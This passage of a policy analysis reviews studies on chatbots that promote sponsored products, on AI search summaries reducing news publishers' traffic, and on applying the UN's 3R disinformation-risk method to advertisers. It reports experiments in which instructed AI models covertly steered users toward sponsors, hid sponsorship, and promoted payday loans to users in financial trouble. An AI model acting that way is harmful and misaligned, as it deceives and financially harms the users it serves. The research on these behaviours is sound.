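Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes sponsored products. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

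Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
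| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat did not significantly change people's choices. Telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. Labels lowered that share only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a fall that could easily be chance. The 35 per cent detection score probably understates how many people saw the labels, because the question was about bias, and someone can know that a book is sponsored without thinking the chatbot's advice is slanted.

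The chatbots rarely promoted books with falsehoods. Clear fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. More often, the chatbots added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly, and these two tactics had the strongest statistical link with people choosing a sponsored book. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. The results still suggest that a fact-checker could approve every sentence in a sponsored answer and miss the bias.

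Participants seemed content with the books they chose. When offered $1 instead, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. But a book is a cheap, low-risk purchase, and a slanted recommendation for a loan or an insurance policy could do much more damage.

### Will a model put a sponsor before the user?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had a clear conflict of interest but weaker instructions than the chatbots Salvi and colleagues ordered to persuade. Each model acted as a travel assistant for a site with sponsorship agreements and had to recommend one of two flights on similar schedules, with the sponsor's flight costing nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude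 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. In another test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline, and GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsor's flight 94 per cent of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models with public weights and two older OpenAI models. The models with public weights recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When they suggested it to someone who had asked for another airline, they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 72 per cent of cases.

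The most worrying result concerns payday lenders, which offer small, expensive, short-term loans. Maier and colleagues instructed the models to promote such lenders to a user in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the ten public models in 958 of 1,000. The scoring counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if the reply warned against the loans. The researchers read 30 replies and put this error below 2 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could be close to 10 per cent even if none of the 30 was wrong. Even at that rate, most of the replies counted as promotions would have been counted correctly.

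The exact rates in these studies can change widely when trials are repeated or graded differently. The original results implied that GPT-4o favoured the sponsor in about 71 per cent of trials, but the figure in the new trials was 45 per cent, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model. The researchers also found that one setting in the software that graded replies could make a rate of roughly 65 per cent look like 4.7 per cent. Auditors comparing chatbots will therefore need to publish their grading software as well as their questions.

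Users can defend themselves well against this kind of bias by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When they did, sponsored picks fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the public models and from 53 per cent to zero for the OpenAI models. But the models had information on both flights and their prices. A table would help less if the operator gave the chatbot information only on sponsors' products. People also need a reason to ask for a table, and only 22 per cent of those who used Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

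These experiments show what a company could easily do with current models, not what OpenAI or Google does. In the flight tests, a few lines of hidden instructions were enough.

### What political persuasion can and can't tell advertisers

Two other studies from 2026 found very different effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) described an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage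 point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

The covert result is reassuring about chatbots that occasionally slip a brand into conversation, but less so about shopping. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy wants a recommendation, has few fixed views about the options and decides within minutes. In those conditions, 40.7 per cent of people using Salvi and colleagues' covert chatbot still chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4 per cent of those using search. People's views on economic policy are probably harder to change than their choice between unfamiliar novels.

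The donation result is closer to a purchase than a change of opinion is, because people gave up real money, but giving to charity is still different from buying a product. The AI also made its case directly, and neither study tested the kind of ad that appears below a ChatGPT answer, which gets only a line or two.

An effect too small to matter in politics could still be valuable to a company. If chatbots advised on 10 million purchases of $100 running shoes, moving 1 per cent of them to one brand would add $10 million to its sales. The advertiser would have a reason to pay for covert influence even if it affected only a small share of users.

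### Does low trust make these ads ineffective?

The United Nations says that people often have little trust in AI services, so ads there are likely to be ineffective. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people who say in surveys that they distrust chatbots may still act on a chatbot's advice. In the book experiment, 55.5 per cent of the people who used the labelled, persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book, even though all of them had been warned that it would promote certain products.

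The brief may still be right about the ads that ChatGPT sells now. Merely putting sponsored books first in a chat had little effect. Only days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, agencies were saying on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The growth in revenue shows that advertisers are willing to try the ads, but not that the ads work. Spread over 100,000 advertisers, $3 billion a year is an average of at most $30,000 each, a small experiment for a large company.

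Evidence on whether ads reduce trust is also mixed. OpenAI said in March that its pilot had no impact on "consumer trust metrics", but did not publish them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reported that most members of a consumer panel would tolerate ads in return for free access but disliked any blurring of information and promotion. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) compared a chatbot without ads with versions that worked personalised product mentions into their replies, some of which disclosed the ads. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated replies with undisclosed ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy.

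Salvi and colleagues saw a similar but smaller reaction. After they revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive versions and hardly changed among people who had used search. Hidden influence may therefore reduce trust in an AI company, but mainly if someone exposes it.

These experiments are a problem for the UN's commercial argument, which assumes that reliable information and effective advertising go together. The honest format sold little, far less than the manipulative one. If labelled ads keep disappointing advertisers, AI companies will have a reason to move paid influence into the answers.

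### What the UN wants AI companies to disclose

The brief asks advertisers to demand that AI companies disclose whether paid content influenced how an answer ranked, summarised or generated information. The companies should also disclose where the content came from, whether anyone altered it and whether it met the company's own safety standards.

Labels for users would be a weak way to meet this request, because they had little effect in the book experiment. An independent auditor could do more with the information. An auditor who read a chatbot's hidden instructions would immediately find the sort of sponsorship that Wu and colleagues tested. Finding a preference that came from training would be harder and would require repeated tests of the model. Salvi and colleagues go further and suggest requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, with audits of both the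 instructions and the model's behaviour.

The United Nations also wants a snapshot of the exact AI-generated content beside each ad, with protection for the user's privacy. OpenAI currently gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI's system writes the queries it matches to ads, that advertisers cannot see these queries, and that the company has no plans to report which prompts led to an ad. A shoe company, for example, can learn that 10,000 people saw its ad but not whether the ad appeared beside dangerous advice from ChatGPT about a running injury.

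OpenAI presents this as a privacy measure, but auditing a random sample of answers would avoid most of the conflict between privacy and transparency. If an auditor privately checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers that had carried ads and found false claims in 50, the true rate would probably be between 4 and 6.5 per cent. Advertisers could learn that figure without seeing any conversations. For a company that wants to know about its own ads, test accounts are a poor substitute, because even the large August audit collected an average of only 19 ads per advertiser.

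Finally, the brief asks governments to provide for public, searchable libraries of the ads shown on AI services. A library that held only the ads would, like Meta's, not show what had appeared beside them. It could also miss much of the advertising if chatbots start to answer questions on a sponsor's behalf. OpenAI said in January that people might soon be able to respond to an ad with questions before deciding whether to buy. Each person could then get a different sales pitch, so a useful library would also need to include the advertiser's instructions to the chatbot and a sample of the replies.

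## AI answers and the income of news publishers

When an AI service answers a question using news articles, the publishers that paid for the reporting may get neither a visitor nor a fee. The United Nations argues that this is depriving publishers of ad income, and that unreliable content then takes the place of their reporting.

### How a summary removes income

A publisher's ad income is its visits times the pages per visit times the revenue per page. Suppose a local news site gets 1,000,000 visits a month, averages 1.5 pages per visit, and earns $20 per thousand pages. Its income is 1,000,000 × 1.5 × $0.02, or $30,000 a month. Suppose also that the site costs $27,000 a month to run and gets 400,000 of its visits from Google search. If AI summaries remove a quarter of those search visits, the site loses $3,000 a month, which is a tenth of its income and all of its profit. Its costs barely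 fall when it loses readers, because a council meeting costs the same to report however many people read the story.

Revenue per page may be falling too. In The Media Leader's *One-third of indie publishers could shut down by next year*, Adam Foley, who runs the media agency Bountiful Cow, said the large amount of AI content was lowering the price of ad views.

Google has less to lose from its AI summaries than publishers do. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and found that at least half of the pages cited in the summaries carried display ads. Google's own search ads still appeared beside the summaries and sometimes above them.

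### Clicks with and without a summary

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

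This does not prove that the summaries caused the gap. Google decides which searches get a summary, and someone who wants a quick fact might not have clicked a link anyway. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some people may not have seen the summaries recorded for their searches.

A randomised trial avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, asked 1,065 American Chrome users to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up for 374 people, and left Google unchanged for 396 others. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, 38 per cent less than the 0.61 among those who did not. These searches ended without such a click 72 per cent of the time when the summary was shown and 54 per cent when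 it was removed.

The two groups behaved much the same on searches that triggered no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. The trial covered only desktop computers and included every kind of website, so the figure for news could be higher or lower.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. They compared English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles during 2024, when Google had introduced summaries in the United States but not in Germany or France. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5 per cent relative to the others. Xu and colleagues quote an estimate of about 15 per cent from an earlier version of this study. The 5 per cent figure is an average over all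 search visits, including those from countries and searches without summaries, so the effect could still be large where a summary appears.

### Google's reply

Google says that AI Overviews help publishers. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that links inside the summaries get more clicks than links outside them. Its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, has said that the clicks are "of higher quality" because fewer people leave a page immediately. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, quotes both in *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, its submission to the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

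Pichai's claim could be true without reassuring publishers, because a link inside a summary may get more clicks than the same link further down the page even if the summary reduces total clicks on links. In the trial, cited links produced only about 8 per cent of clicks.

The trial also contradicts Reid's claim. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how quickly they left. People with summaries were no more satisfied with their searches, and they did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often. The trial lasted only two weeks, though, and Google could still be right that better answers will gradually lead people to search more.

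### How much of the fall in traffic do summaries explain?

Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). FIPP, a publishers' trade association, gives a newer Chartbeat figure of 38 per cent for the year to April 2026.

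The November comparison starts from an unusually high point. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that search traffic was 21 per cent below its May 2023 level, so it must have risen by about 18 per cent before it fell by a third (0.79 ÷ 0.67 = 1.18). November 2024 was also the month of a US presidential election, when people look up more news than usual. The year to April 2026 did not start in an election month, so the election does not explain the fall over that period.

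The table multiplies the trial's 38 per cent by four estimates of how often Google shows a summary.

| Source of the estimate | Searches with a summary | Implied loss of search visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, US searches | about 10% | 4% |
| Xu and colleagues, trending searches, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 5% |
| Chapekis and colleagues, March 2025 | 18% | 7% |
| Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | 42% | 16% |

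Even the highest estimate accounts for only about half of the fall that Chartbeat recorded. It is probably too high for news, because Google has largely kept summaries off searches about hard news. For the local site in the example, a 16 per cent loss would mean 64,000 fewer visits and $1,920 less income a month. The rest of the fall could come from changes in how Google ranks pages, less interest in the news, or people using chatbots and Google's AI Mode, a search page that works like a chatbot. Chatbots send few of these readers back to publishers. Google search sends publishers 500 times as many visitors as ChatGPT does, according to the Reuters Institute.

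Publishers were losing visitors before AI answers appeared. Over about three years, visits to news sites from Facebook fell by 43 per cent and from X by 46 per cent. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to news sites were falling before Google launched its summaries in May 2024, while visits from search engines were broadly stable. Afterwards both fell. The timing fits the publishers' complaint, but Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024.

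Losses differ widely between publishers. Small publishers have lost the most search traffic, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), although direct visits have made up part of the loss for news sites in general. The US publisher Ziff Davis lost about 37 per cent of its visits from Google's unpaid results, according to Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026). *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the company appeared in AI Overviews 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks it got. Most links in ordinary search results also go unclicked, so these appearances cannot be counted as 2.7 billion lost readers.

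### The Daily Mail's 89 per cent

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, warned that the newspaper's click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks on its link, was 89 per cent lower on desktop computers in Britain when Google showed a summary. The rate was 25.23 per cent when the Daily Mail ranked in the top ten results and Google showed no summary, and 2.79 per cent when Google showed a summary along with a visible Daily Mail link. The United Nations brief wrongly describes this as an 89 per cent decrease in visits to DMG Media's sites.

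Summaries appeared for only about 14 per cent of the 5,000 search terms DMG tracked in Britain. If every term had brought the same traffic, the Daily Mail would have lost about 12 per cent of its search visits (0.14 × 0.89). The loss as a share of all its visits would have been smaller, because many readers go directly to the site. In October 2025 its search director, Carly Steven, said the effect on traffic had not been catastrophic, according to Briefly's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. Summaries were not appearing for many of the search terms the Daily Mail cared about.

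The 89 per cent may also exaggerate the effect of a summary on clicks, because DMG compared searches that showed a summary with different searches that did not. For instance, people who type "Daily Mail" into Google nearly always want the site, and their searches could raise the average clickthrough rate for searches without a summary. Steven had given lower figures of 56.1 per cent on desktop and 48.2 per cent on mobile in May 2025, according to Press Gazette. Brooker (2025), in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*, reports a loss of almost 50 per cent across British publishers. All three figures are closer to the trial's 38 per cent.

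The brief's endnote for the claim leads to an article about five American publishers suing Google over advertising technology. The brief's mistake of describing DMG's figure as a fall in visits may have come from press coverage, since Campaign Asia's *The weather is changing* described it the same way.

### The warning about independent publishers

The brief also says AI search could force a third of the Independent Publishers Alliance's members to close "within the coming year". This was an estimate by one board member, Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media Group. In September 2025 Dicker told The Media Leader that about 100 of the members' 300 websites were unlikely to survive the next 15 months if nothing changed.

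That period ends in December 2026. The United Nations wrote "the coming year" in April, which moved the deadline to spring 2027. It also referred to members instead of websites, although one member can own several sites, and it left out Dicker's condition.

Dicker said in 2025 that some sites had already shut and that Candr had laid off staff. By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have published a count of closures among the 300, so the forecast is still unconfirmed. A low count would not necessarily prove Dicker wrong, because the CMA intervened in June.

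### From lost income to misinformation

Many publishers have cut jobs after losing traffic. Business Insider cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 per cent, and Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blaming the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review. But Business Insider's fall is measured from April 2022, two years before Google launched its summaries. Managers may also find it easier to blame Google than their own decisions.

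The evidence is weaker for local news, where the loss of a single newsroom can leave a town without a reporter. The head of the Local Media Consortium, a cooperative of local publishers, told AdExchanger that their traffic had fallen by 25 to 50 per cent. The estimate comes from an interested party. Local papers were also closing long before AI, as advertising moved to the big platforms.

Summaries can still harm local reporting indirectly. They tend to replace recipes, television guides and how-to articles, which attract readers cheaply and help pay for court and council reporters. A newspaper that loses this income may cut court and council reporting first, because it costs more.

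The claim that cheap content fills the gaps left by lost news outlets has the least support. The United Nations cites a 2024 survey in which 54 per cent of advertisers thought generative AI had contributed to a decline in media quality, but this measures only opinion. Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI text, is a better example. However, most AI content farms publish lifestyle articles, and people who lose their local paper may turn to a Facebook group or not replace it at all. Researchers could compare towns that recently lost a paper with similar towns that kept one, and count the false stories that people in each read.

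AI summaries can also misinform people directly. Xu and colleagues split the summaries they collected into 98,020 claims and found that 4.1 per cent conflicted with the pages cited. Another 7 per cent had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. The cited websites were, on average, more credible than the other results on the first page, so bad sources don't fully explain the errors. Readers who don't click through are unlikely to notice them.

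### Payment by AI companies

The brief calls for AI companies to pay for the journalism they use. Several have signed deals with large publishers. OpenAI, for example, has deals with the Guardian and Axios, and Amazon has deals with the New York Times and Condé Nast. Google began offering publishers money in December 2025, though it did not describe the money as payment for AI use. By October 2026 it was running licensing pilots and testing payments, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

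Few publishers expect to make much from these deals. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 news executives, 20 per cent expected substantial income from AI companies, 49 per cent a minor contribution and 20 per cent nothing. Those expecting nothing were mostly local publishers, public broadcasters and publishers in smaller countries. Licensing may therefore help least in the places where the UN fears gaps in coverage.

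The trial allows a rough estimate of what a fair payment might be. Other websites lost about 230 clicks per thousand summaries. If each visit earns 3 cents, as at the example site, Google would have to pay those websites a total of about $6.90 per thousand summaries to replace their lost advertising income. This estimate excludes income from readers who would have subscribed. Dicker wants payment each time an AI service uses an article, because a company can copy a page once and use it in many answers.

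Publishers' lawsuits against Google over AI Overviews have not yet forced it to pay, and Abu-Fadel reports that they have stalled. The delay favours Google, since a small publisher could go out of business before it gets a judgment.

On 3 June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, decided that Google must let news publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews and out of the training of its models, according to the British Copyright Council. Google must also credit the articles it uses with a clear link and give publishers data on how people respond to them. The law firm Steptoe notes that Google may not penalise publishers in ordinary search for opting out. The publisher DMG had complained that it could keep its articles out of the summaries only by giving up search traffic.

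These rules give publishers control and information but not money. Opting out may not bring readers back, because Google can still answer the question with a summary of other sources. A publisher gains bargaining power only if many others opt out too. If the most reliable publishers opted out and Google did not pay them, its summaries might rely on worse sources, which would damage the information integrity the UN wants to protect.

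### Journalism funds and spending on news

The brief calls for advertisers to set up journalism funds but does not suggest how much they should give or who should choose the recipients. One-thousandth of WPP Media's advertising forecast for 2026 would be $1.3 billion, enough for 13,000 reporters at $100,000 each. Someone independent of the donors would need to choose the recipients, because a newspaper that relied on a fund might hesitate to investigate the companies behind it.

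Buying more ads on news sites is simpler, but fewer visits leave fewer ad views to buy, so advertisers would have to pay more for each one to make up the lost revenue. If the local site in the example lost a tenth of its visits, its revenue per thousand pages would have to rise from $20 to $22.22. Some of that increase could come from advertisers that stop using brand-safety filters to block ordinary news, since more bidders for the same ad space would tend to raise its price.

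## The 3R approach, step by step

The 3R approach is the UN's method for deciding which risks to deal with first: research the problem, rate the risk and choose a response. The United Nations' *From Principles to Practice* (2025), the first brief in the series, explains the method and ends with a 12-page guide to it. The UN wrote the guide for governments and other organisations that face disinformation campaigns. The 2026 brief recommends the method to advertisers in two pages.

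An invented case shows how the method would work. On a Monday afternoon, an attacker injures several people at a railway station. Two hours later, a machine-written news site names an innocent local delivery driver as the suspect. A customer sends the shoe company a screenshot of its ad beside the article. By evening, the article has 900 views, and members of one local Facebook group are sharing it.

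On Tuesday an account with two million followers repeats the claim. By evening the article has nearly 2 million views and newspapers are reporting the rumour. People are posting the driver's address and calling for a crowd to gather there.

The case resembles Channel3Now's false report about the Southport attacker, except that this site really is machine-written. Assuming there is a screenshot is generous, because a company whose ads run on 44,000 websites would usually hear about such an article only after it had spread, if at all.

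### Research

The guide describes three kinds of research.

- **Desk review** collects what other people have already found. The shoe company could check whether the site is on an existing list of AI content farms.
- **Situational analysis** maps the political, social and media conditions in a place, including its laws, its press freedom and how well people can judge what they read. The company would want to know whether the town has a newspaper that could correct the story.
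- **Campaign analysis** examines a particular false claim and the people spreading it.

The UN suggests analysing campaigns with a set of questions known as ABCDE (actors, behaviour, content, degree and effect), from a 2020 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The shoe company's answers to these questions would change quickly.

| Question | Monday evening | Tuesday evening |
|---|---|---|
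| Actors: who is behind the claim, and how influential are they? | An unknown site owner who seems to want ad income | The site, plus an account with two million followers |
| Behaviour: what tactics do they use, and is there a pattern? | Unchecked machine-written news; one earlier false story | Reposts on several platforms, some perhaps from fake accounts |
| Content: what is the false claim? | The driver is the attacker | The same, now with the driver's address |
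| Degree: who is seeing it, and where? | 900 views, one local group | Nearly 2 million views, several platforms, newspapers |
| Effect: what harm is it doing? | None known | Threats, and a call for a crowd |

Campaign analysis is the only research that has to wait for the attack. The company would need to do most of the rest beforehand, because it wouldn't have time to study a town's media on the evening of a crisis.

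The United Nations also warns that public anger can be fake. People who run influence campaigns target the places that journalists and decision-makers watch, to make a view held by few people look common. If the shoe company received 100 furious messages on Tuesday, it would need to check whether they came from 100 customers or from one person with 100 accounts. Organisations can easily misjudge opinion even without such interference. In one global survey, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but respondents underestimated other people's willingness by an average of 26 percentage points.

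### Rating the risk

The guide sorts risks into four levels by their source, spread and impact. The table below condenses it.

| | Very low | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Little credibility or influence; no history of manipulation | Little credibility or influence; possible history of manipulation | Mid-level influencers or groups; clear malicious intent; signs of coordination | Powerful influencers or networks; clear malicious intent; coordination across platforms and countries |
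| Spread | Little or none; interest fades within a day | Confined to a small group; rises slightly for less than a week | Reaches other platforms; early interest from news media | Rapid and wide; mainstream news coverage |
| Impact | No evidence of harm; no call to action | No evidence of harm; no call to action | Possible disruption; direct or indirect calls to action; public confusion | Immediate or potentially serious disruption; exploits a volatile situation |
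| Action | Routine monitoring | Routine monitoring; use the findings in planning | Immediate response, with resources to limit the damage | Urgent, coordinated response led by senior people |

On Monday evening the risk is low. The site has little influence, the article has stayed within one group and there is no sign of harm. The earlier false story is the main reason not to choose "very low".

On Tuesday evening the risk is high, judging by spread and impact. The source is harder to rate, because both of the upper levels list "clear malicious intent" and the site's owner may only want clicks. The guide's definition of an adversary includes people who undermine reliable information for money, which might cover a content farm. Even so, someone who followed the table closely could leave the site at "low" while a crowd gathered outside the driver's home.

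The guide gives no rule for combining the three ratings. The safest rule for an advertiser would be to take the higher of the spread and impact ratings, and to use the source mainly to decide how to respond. A false story puts an innocent person in the same danger whether it came from a foreign intelligence service or from someone trying to sell ads.

The rating can also change faster than the company checks it. If views double every two hours, an article goes from 900 to about 1.8 million in 22 hours. A company that checked once a day would see the risk jump from low to high and miss "moderate". The UN calls for real-time assessment, which for most advertisers would mean automatic alerts, because few have staff to watch obscure websites overnight.

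### Choosing a response

The UN divides responses by aim. Prevention builds long-term resilience, protection prepares for a particular danger, mitigation limits the damage as it happens, and recovery repairs it afterwards. Each aim has five kinds of measure, making a grid of 20 boxes. In the guide, they contain mostly advice for public bodies, such as working with schools and protecting journalists. The shoe company might fill them like this.

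| Kind of measure | Prevention: before the attack | Protection: Monday | Mitigation: Tuesday | Recovery: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and advocacy | Put a right to placement records in the agency's contract | Report the article to the ad exchange | Ask the exchange to suspend the site's seller account | Press exchanges to check new sites better |
| Strategic communications | Decide who can approve a public statement | Draft one but don't publish it | Say that the claim is false and the ads have stopped, without repeating the driver's name | Publish what the company paid and what it has changed |
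| Community engagement | Make contacts among local reporters and civic groups | Ask them what they are hearing | Pass on confirmed information from the police | Ask the driver and local groups what would help |
| Education and capacity building | Train buyers to recognise content farms | Brief customer-service staff | Give shop staff an accurate answer for customers | Use the case in training |
| Operations and security | Limit spending on unknown sites | Block the site; save the page and the auction logs | Block related sites; protect staff who receive threats | Seek a refund; check that the blocks worked |

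The company should block the site on Monday, although the table lists only monitoring and planning at that level. The table makes more sense for a press office, which may do best to ignore an obscure rumour because a denial would draw attention to it. An advertiser can block a site silently and at almost no cost. If the site turns out to be a real local paper that made an honest mistake, the company can unblock it a week later.

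On Tuesday a nervous manager might also add "attack" and "suspect" to the company's list of banned words. That would take money away from the newspapers correcting the story, even though the United Nations says responses must not damage information integrity.

Blocking the site protects the shoe company but barely reduces the site's income, because the next-highest bidder usually gets the space for slightly less. Suppose the page carries five ads and gets 2 million views. At the ANA's average open-auction price of $3.58 per thousand ads shown, the article would bring in nearly $36,000, or about $26,000 after intermediaries' fees. Suspending the site's seller account would reduce its income far more, although it could also cut off respectable sites that share the account. Advertisers could agree to boycott the site, but joint action can raise legal problems.

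The guide gives three timeframes for responses: the first 48 hours, one week to three months, and anything longer. It omits days three to seven. The slip is small, but in this case the company would be deciding during those days whether to resume advertising and what to tell the public.

### What the 2026 brief adds for advertisers

The United Nations tells advertisers to look beyond brand safety and monitor four kinds of risk. In the invented case, the four risks would look like this on Monday evening.

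| Sphere of risk | The brief's example | The shoe company on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | AI infrastructure | Its buying software chose the site and may choose similar ones |
| Reputational | What appears beside the ad | One customer has a screenshot |
| Legal | Intellectual property | The site may have defamed the driver; the company's own exposure is probably small |
| Commercial | Waste, fraud and ineffective ads | It has spent perhaps $2 |

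All four risks are mainly to the advertiser. None clearly covers the danger to the driver, which is the greatest, so a company could fill in the chart honestly and conclude that it had nothing to worry about. The brief partly closes this gap by telling advertisers to use 3R alongside "applicable corporate responsibility and due diligence frameworks". Elsewhere it cites the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which companies are supposed to consider the harm they may contribute to. Adding a fifth row to the chart for harm to the public would be simpler.

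The brief also recommends oversight by the board or senior executives. A media buyer may need to block a site without waiting for them to meet, so they should set the rules in advance, such as a limit on how much the company may spend on sites that nobody has checked. A board could also settle the conflict between a marketing department that wants cheap views and a legal department that wants safe ones.

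Finally, the brief asks advertisers to publish their risk assessments and work directly with civil society groups, so that outsiders can check the findings. This is a lot to ask, because a company's lawyers may worry that its admissions will be used in a lawsuit. The brief also sets no standard format, so companies could easily publish statements of good intentions with no figures. A useful assessment would at least give the share of spending that went to unchecked sites, the number of sites the company blocked, and how long each blocked site had carried its ads.

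### When small risks add up

The risk table works best for a single claim that spreads. It is less suited to most of the money that advertisers send to content farms, because that money goes in tiny amounts to pages that hardly anyone discusses.

TAG estimates that AI slop receives 1.3 to 2.4 per cent of open-web spending. If the shoe company spent its entire $100,000 on the open web, $1,300 to $2,400 would go to AI slop, spread across roughly 570 to 1,060 sites at the average of $2.27 per site. Nearly all of these sites would individually rate "very low" in the table, where the listed response is routine monitoring. Across the whole open web, the same percentages come to more than $1 billion a year.

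The chance of a serious incident also grows with the number of sites. Suppose the company pays 1,000 such sites, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing something in a given year that leads to a high-risk incident. If the chances are independent, the company has a 63 per cent chance of facing at least one such incident that year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), even if every site's rating is correct.

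An advertiser could fix this by rating its total spending on unchecked sites as one risk, for instance low if it is under 0.5 per cent and high if it is over 3 per cent. Publishing these totals would help more than any single company's precautions, because researchers could add them up to see how much money content farms receive from advertisers as a group.

The guide gives few such numbers. Its risk table has only two, a day and a week, which are limits on how long interest lasts. It does not define "moderate circulation" or a "mid-level influencer", so two careful people could rate the same article differently. A bigger company might also dismiss a level of attention that would ruin a small one. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since 10,000 views mean more in a small town than in a large country, but each company could write down its own thresholds before a crisis.

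Staffing may be a harder problem. The United Nations says the core work should be done by people skilled in communications, research, data analysis and policy, with access to good data. A multinational may already employ them, but a business that buys its ads through Google's default settings probably doesn't. The guide gives no cost estimate because costs vary between organisations. It suggests that those with little money use public data and partnerships. For a small advertiser, a short list of approved sites that the owner could draw up in an afternoon might offer nearly as much protection as the whole of 3R.

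### Has anyone tested it?

Neither UN brief names a company that uses 3R or reports a trial or evaluation of it. Parts of the method have a longer record. The United Nations says a growing number of governments and organisations use ABCDE and DISARM, a framework for documenting the tactics of influence campaigns. But this doesn't show that either framework leads to better decisions, and most of those users aren't buying ads.

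The UN says no single solution suits everyone and calls 3R a "practical starting point" that organisations should adapt. It presents the risk table as an example and the list of responses as incomplete, and it recommends regular reviews and case studies. This flexibility answers many of the objections above, since an advertiser can add a row for public harm or a limit on total spending.

Flexibility makes the method harder to test, though. If every company sets its own thresholds, a failure can always be blamed on the thresholds rather than the method, and one company's "moderate" can't be compared with another's. Some of the guide's measures of success are also hard to test. "Faster response times" can be measured, but almost any organisation could claim "stronger partnerships" and "improved preparedness".

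Researchers could run a basic test cheaply by taking 100 false claims from past years, giving several teams only the information available on the first day, and asking each team to rate them. If the teams often disagreed, the levels would need clearer definitions. If they agreed but rated the claims that later caused riots no higher than the ones that disappeared, the table would be useful for tracking a crisis but not for predicting one. Researchers could also have some advertisers use 3R for a year while similar ones carried on as before, then compare how much each group spent on content farms.

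### From Cannes to New York

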